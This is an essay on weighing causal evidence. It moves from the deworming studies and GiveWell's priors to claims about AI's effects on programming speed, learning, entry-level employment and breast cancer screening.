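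Long-term evidence from elsewhere is thin. Kevin Croke's *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy* found better basic maths and reading scores years after a deworming experiment in Uganda, but that experiment involved preschool children. A study of Rockefeller's hookworm campaign in the American South found higher adult earnings, but it was a natural experiment.

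There are many more short-term trials, and these seem to conflict with the Kenyan result. Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, two organisations that publish systematic reviews, concluded that mass deworming has little or no benefit. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis and public policy*, concluded that it helps. Their estimates of how much weight children gain are nevertheless very similar:

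| Review | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2015 | 0.08 kg | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Campbell, 2016 | 0.09 kg | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Croke and colleagues, earlier working paper | 0.13 kg | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Cochrane, 2019 | 0.11 kg | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Croke and colleagues, 2024 | 0.14 kg | 0.05 to 0.23 |

*A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper on treating tropical diseases, also notes that the estimates have converged. Much of the dispute comes from treating a confidence interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect. Cochrane's 2015 reviewers wrote that there was "substantial evidence" of no benefit, but their interval includes a gain of 0.27 kg. However, the more favourable reviews are not fully independent of the trial, because Miguel and Kremer co-authored both. In their 2024 results for all mass-treatment trials, the effects on height,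 arm circumference and haemoglobin were not statistically significant. Another large analysis, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, used data on individual participants and found that mass treatment probably has little to no effect on nutrition or cognitive development.

The average benefit can be small even when a few children benefit much more. If a tenth of the children gain 1.3 kg and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.13 kg. Croke and colleagues estimate an average gain of 0.65 kg in trials that treated only children known to be infected.

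It is still hard to see how such gains could raise adult income by a tenth. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues calculate that the improvement in nutrition is too small to explain the full effect in Busia. They add that benefits usually shrink at each step from health to schooling to earnings, but here they seem to grow. In a comment on Roodman's first post, Howard White asked why anyone would base a global recommendation on one study when dozens of others had found so little. Roodman answered that long-term benefits could be much larger than short-term ones. This fits the data, but the short-term trials cannot confirm it. After examining the evidence, Roodman was less confident that the Kenyan result would hold elsewhere.

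### Conclusions and decisions

In 1955 the statistician John Tukey distinguished conclusions, which are judgements about what is true, from decisions about what to do. Cochrane tells its reviewers not to make recommendations, but a donor has to choose something to fund. Weak evidence can be enough for a decision when little would be lost if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Only observational studies link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness in children, but doctors can strongly recommend acetaminophen instead of aspirin for a child with chicken pox, because it relieves pain and fever about as well.

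Deworming is cheap enough for similar reasoning to apply. When Roodman wrote, GiveWell was discounting the Kenyan earnings gain by about 99%. It divided the gain by roughly ten because infections elsewhere were lighter, and by ten again for caution. Suppose a person would otherwise earn $1,000 a year. A gain of 10.9% is worth $109 a year, or $1.09 after the discount. If that smaller gain begins eight years after treatment and lasts 40 years, and each year of delay reduces its value by 4%, the total is worth about $16 today, compared with a cost of $2.40 for 2.4 years of treatment at around $1 a year.

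A 99.9% discount, however, would reduce the benefit to $1.60, less than the cost. The decision can therefore depend on whether the discount should be 99% or 99.9%, which no existing study can settle. The tenfold cut for caution also resembled the round-number discounts that Karnofsky had criticised in 2011.

GiveWell has since become less enthusiastic about deworming. In 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on happiness, pointed out that GiveWell assumed a constant benefit for 40 years, although the measured effects had shrunk at each follow-up. They estimated a decline of 12% a year, which would cut the total benefit by 60%. Cohen replied that if the effect was declining, it must have started above the average, so their calculation began too low. He also thought that chance or changes in how the surveys measured earnings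 might explain the decline. He gave equal weight to a constant and a declining effect, which lowered GiveWell's estimate by 10%. McGuire and colleagues later accepted the higher starting point and revised their estimated reduction to between 10% and 30%. Miranda Kaplan, a communications associate at GiveWell, said its overall view of deworming had not changed much.

Devex reported that GiveWell also removed deworming from its list of top charities in 2022 because of the uncertainty, though it still estimated that deworming was highly cost-effective. By May 2025 GiveWell no longer considered deworming a high priority. It planned to stop funding programmes in Kenya and Pakistan after 2027 but to continue in four Nigerian states, where infections were still fairly common (GiveWell, 2025). In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22,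 so there were far fewer infections left to treat.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), published in January 2026, estimates that about $10 million of grants in India did about eight times as much good as giving the money directly to poor people. GiveWell's usual bar is ten times, but the estimate is very uncertain, and GiveWell says it would make the grants again. The estimate still relies on the earlier assumptions about lifetime income. A fifth survey of the Kenyan participants was under way in 2023, and GiveWell expects to update its views based on the results. In September 2025, the researchers posted a plan for analysing part of the survey.

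### How much depends on the prior

McGuire and colleagues also objected that GiveWell's prior seemed to determine nearly all of the result, and said that if so, GiveWell should make this clear and defend it. The figures support this objection. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues report that GiveWell rated deworming at 12 to 19 times as cost-effective as cash. If the benefit is proportional to the income effect, the 1% prior alone would have given about 9 to 14 times, so some programmes would have passed the tenfold bar without any trial evidence. The prior also flattened the decline in the effect over time. The measured effect fell from 0.234 to 0.066 in log income between the first and last follow-ups, but GiveWell's adjusted estimates fell only from 1.6% to 1.3%.

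How confident GiveWell is in its prior matters as much as the 1% itself. Suppose the standard error of the pooled result is 6 percentage points, which would make it borderline significant. The best guess then depends on the prior's standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the trial | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 1.2 points | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 points | 20% | 3.0% |
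| 6 points | 50% | 6.0% |

On this assumption, GiveWell's estimate implies that GiveWell was about 95% sure, before considering the trial, that the effect lay between −1.4% and 3.4%. Someone who found an effect of 5% or 6% easier to believe could arrive at twice GiveWell's figure from the same trial. GiveWell had also known the trial's results for years when it published these numbers, and it is hard to say what one would have believed without them.

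Karnofsky acknowledged in 2011 that people can disagree about which comparisons should inform a prior. He still preferred to rely on intuition, and to say so openly, because he thought a formal prior would leave out too much of what he knew. He admitted that relying on intuition could become an excuse for believing what one wants.

The essay *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* argues that intuitions about society have a poor record. Its main example is the minimum wage. Theory and simple regressions both suggested that it would raise unemployment, and most economists believed this until the 2000s. The essay's author, who trained in economics, now thinks they were probably wrong. Economists still disagree, and commenters disputed several of the essay's other examples. But if economists can be wrong about a question they have studied so heavily, a plausible story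 about worms and wages deserves little confidence.

Discrediting the studies does not make such a story more reliable. In the formula, doubts about intuition increase the prior variance, which gives even a weak study more weight. If a reader doubles the standard deviation of both the prior and the study's error, the best guess stays the same but is twice as uncertain. A weak study also reduces uncertainty very little, since a study with a weight of 4% lowers the standard deviation by only 2%. The reader may therefore end up with the same best guess as before, as Karnofsky says, but has no grounds for his unqualified conclusion that X causes Y.

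A prior can also rest on evidence. GiveWell based its prior partly on evidence about possible mechanisms, including research on how birthweight affects later earnings. Another starting point is the record of similar programmes, most of which have had small effects or none. That record would put the prior for a typical X near zero, however natural it seems that X would cause Y.

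## Applying the same checks to claims about AI's effects

Claims about AI's effects have the same form as Karnofsky's question, with AI as X and anything from programming speed to cancer detection as Y. Readers can likewise ask whom the researchers compared, what closer checking found, and how widely the result applies. Claims about AI are harder to assess in one respect, because AI changes every few months, unlike fish or preschool.

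### Programming speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial conducted for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI. Because the same developers worked under both conditions, differences in skill between AI users and non-users could not explain the result.

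Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If the researchers had relied on the developers' estimates, they would have reported a large benefit. Surveys of time saved depend on the same kind of belief. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), for example, 19% of workers in the Danish workplaces most supportive of chatbots reported saving over an hour a day.

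The trial covers a narrow case, though. The developers knew their code unusually well, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

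One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 22 of the 100 hours. But if the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Randomization can't correct this because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

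Developers left other tasks unfinished after they were assigned, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

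When METR tried to repeat the study, it collected data on more than 800 tasks but didn't trust the results. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* inaccurately reported that METR had been unable to repeat the study. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from choosing between tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result about the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to later ones.

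### Learning

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, 52 (about 3%) met their standard for strong causal evidence. The others include descriptive work and literature reviews that were not designed to isolate a cause, so the low share does not by itself support Karnofsky's complaint about uninformative studies. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomized trials or natural experiments. A language model did the first screening, people then reviewed 97 papers, and 32 met the standard.

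Results differed across the 52 papers. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In a trial with 24 Canadian programming students, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but often didn't understand what they had submitted. A natural experiment on a maths platform is consistent with this. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than problems with graphs, and they later did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests.

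The distinction between understanding and outsourcing is sensible, but it has weaker support than the randomized comparisons in the trials behind it. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar subject with generative AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more, both immediately and a week later. But the students chose how to use the AI. The gains lasted better among those who asked for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays, and the more curious students may have asked for more explanations. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the evidence doesn't establish a cause.

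Some of the good studies also contradict each other, as in the parody. Turkish high school students who practised with a general chatbot did worse in an exam than those whose AI tutor gave hints and withheld answers. Yet in a trial of GPT-5 with 199 American college students, those who immediately got answers and explanations scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. The results may differ because the Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers, or because of the students' ages, the subject or the model.

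Several of the trials compare one use of AI with another. In a five-month Python course, 770 Taiwanese high school students all had the same tutor, built on GPT-4o, but only some received practice problems chosen to suit their progress. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. Because every student had the tutor, the result is useful for designing one but not for deciding whether a school should have one.

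Most of the new student trials took place in higher education, and three had between 20 and 24 participants, about the size that Karnofsky mocks. The lasting gains that Walker and colleagues report were measured at most a week later. Earlier studies were often as brief. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the review's first edition, mentions one-time experiments of 20 minutes. A school deciding on a policy for several years has to extrapolate a long way from these short studies.

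### Entry-level jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment comes from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, a GPT-4-based estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks.

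Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, although a general slump in the exposed occupations should have affected them too. Firms were hiring fewer young people, but there was no sign that they were dismissing more.

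Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and say that they don't estimate a causal effect. They could not see which firms had adopted AI. They did test other explanations by adding controls to a regression that compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| What the regression controls for | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
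| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether researchers should do so. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is better. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. With all three controls, the data are compatible with both no gap and the original gap.

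The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the boom, and most of that reversal came before ChatGPT. The reversal doesn't explain the remaining 17 points.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in a national survey, with an interval that includes zero, and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain part of the difference in other industries. The payroll sample also has too many large firms, so it would miss young people who found work at small ones. The original records are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to rerun the analysis, but Brynjolfsson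 and colleagues publish results by occupation and offer their code.

Unlike the American team, Humlum and Vestergaard had a record of who was using AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official employment records. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Among individual users, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours.

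This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has limits. Workers on both sides of the comparison had used chatbots, including about 40% of those whose employers did not promote them. Employers also chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been growing for other reasons, which could hide job losses. The records also end in December 2024, while in the American data the gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

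Two other explanations have attracted most of the debate. One is the rise in interest rates in 2022. According to Brookings, an American research institute, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release, which fits the interest-rate explanation better than the AI one. However, the gap kept growing after rates had peaked, and the interest-rate control in the table hardly changes it. That control isn't ideal, because it relies on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods.

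The other is remote work. If new employees learn less when their colleagues are at home, firms may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings to argue that AI exposure is a proxy for working from home, because the same occupations tend to have both. Controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring in their data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link. As in the fish example, noisy measures can lead a regression to attribute an effect to the wrong factor, so the disagreement may partly reflect which factor each dataset measures better.

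Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, also favours remote work as an explanation. He notes that employment has fallen slightly more since 2019 among young Americans without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, than among young graduates. But he cites census research showing that, after late 2022, initial employment fell by about five points among graduates from the 10% of college majors most exposed to AI, relative to other graduates. A Finnish study he cites found no systematic displacement of young workers through September 2025.

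Graduates entering the job market in 2026 should have been the most affected so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in their unemployment that summer, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the payroll study. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead still counts as employed, and the payroll data show growth in jobs less exposed to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

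Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has declined at large American firms, and the decline is well documented. AI may explain some of it. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, a pattern that remote work and interest rates don't obviously predict. But we don't know how much of the decline is due to AI, and it is still hard to rule out that none of it is.

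### Breast screening

The evidence that AI improves breast screening is much better. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the AI as Transpara version 1.7.0. The analysis excluded only 19 women, so missing data was a far smaller problem than METR's missing tasks.

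Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The AI did not cause more false alarms, since 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. It also reduced the radiologists' workload.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial's main purpose was to show that AI would not increase these cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly met that goal. Hall's article leads with a 16% fall in invasive interval cancers, from 89 to 75, which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

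The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may also partly reflect cancers that would never have caused harm. Together with the interval cancer rates, these percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening found 1.4 more, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two more years. Finding such cancers early is the purpose of screening, but harmless ones raise the percentage just as much as dangerous ones. If the AI is mainly finding dangerous cancers sooner, later rounds of screening should find fewer of them.

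So the trial supports the claim that this program helps Swedish radiologists find more cancers with less work and without more false alarms. It didn't measure whether fewer women die. The result may also differ in countries such as the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Proofs, forecasts and replaced models

Claims about what AI can do often don't need these checks. If an AI system writes a proof that passes a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, then the theorem is proved. One success is enough to establish the ability, even without a control group. A comparison is needed only for causal claims, such as the claim that AI is speeding up mathematics, which depends on what mathematicians would have done without it.

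Forecasts of unprecedented events have no body of studies to review. Humlum and Vestergaard quote two very different forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. The Danish results don't show which forecast is right. Amodei's concerns systems more capable than the chatbots of 2024, and the absence of widespread job losses in the payroll data through June 2026 rules out only the fastest version of it. Researchers can test some of the assumptions in such a forecast, such as how quickly firms adopt AI, but the rest depends on argument and extrapolation, which Karnofsky's post gives no method for judging.

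Even a careful study may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. If that model failed to help, the result is weak evidence about a better one, though a benefit is more likely to persist. The model's age matters less when users can keep the version that researchers tested. A hospital can go on using Transpara 1.7.0 for years, but few programmers would now choose to work with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
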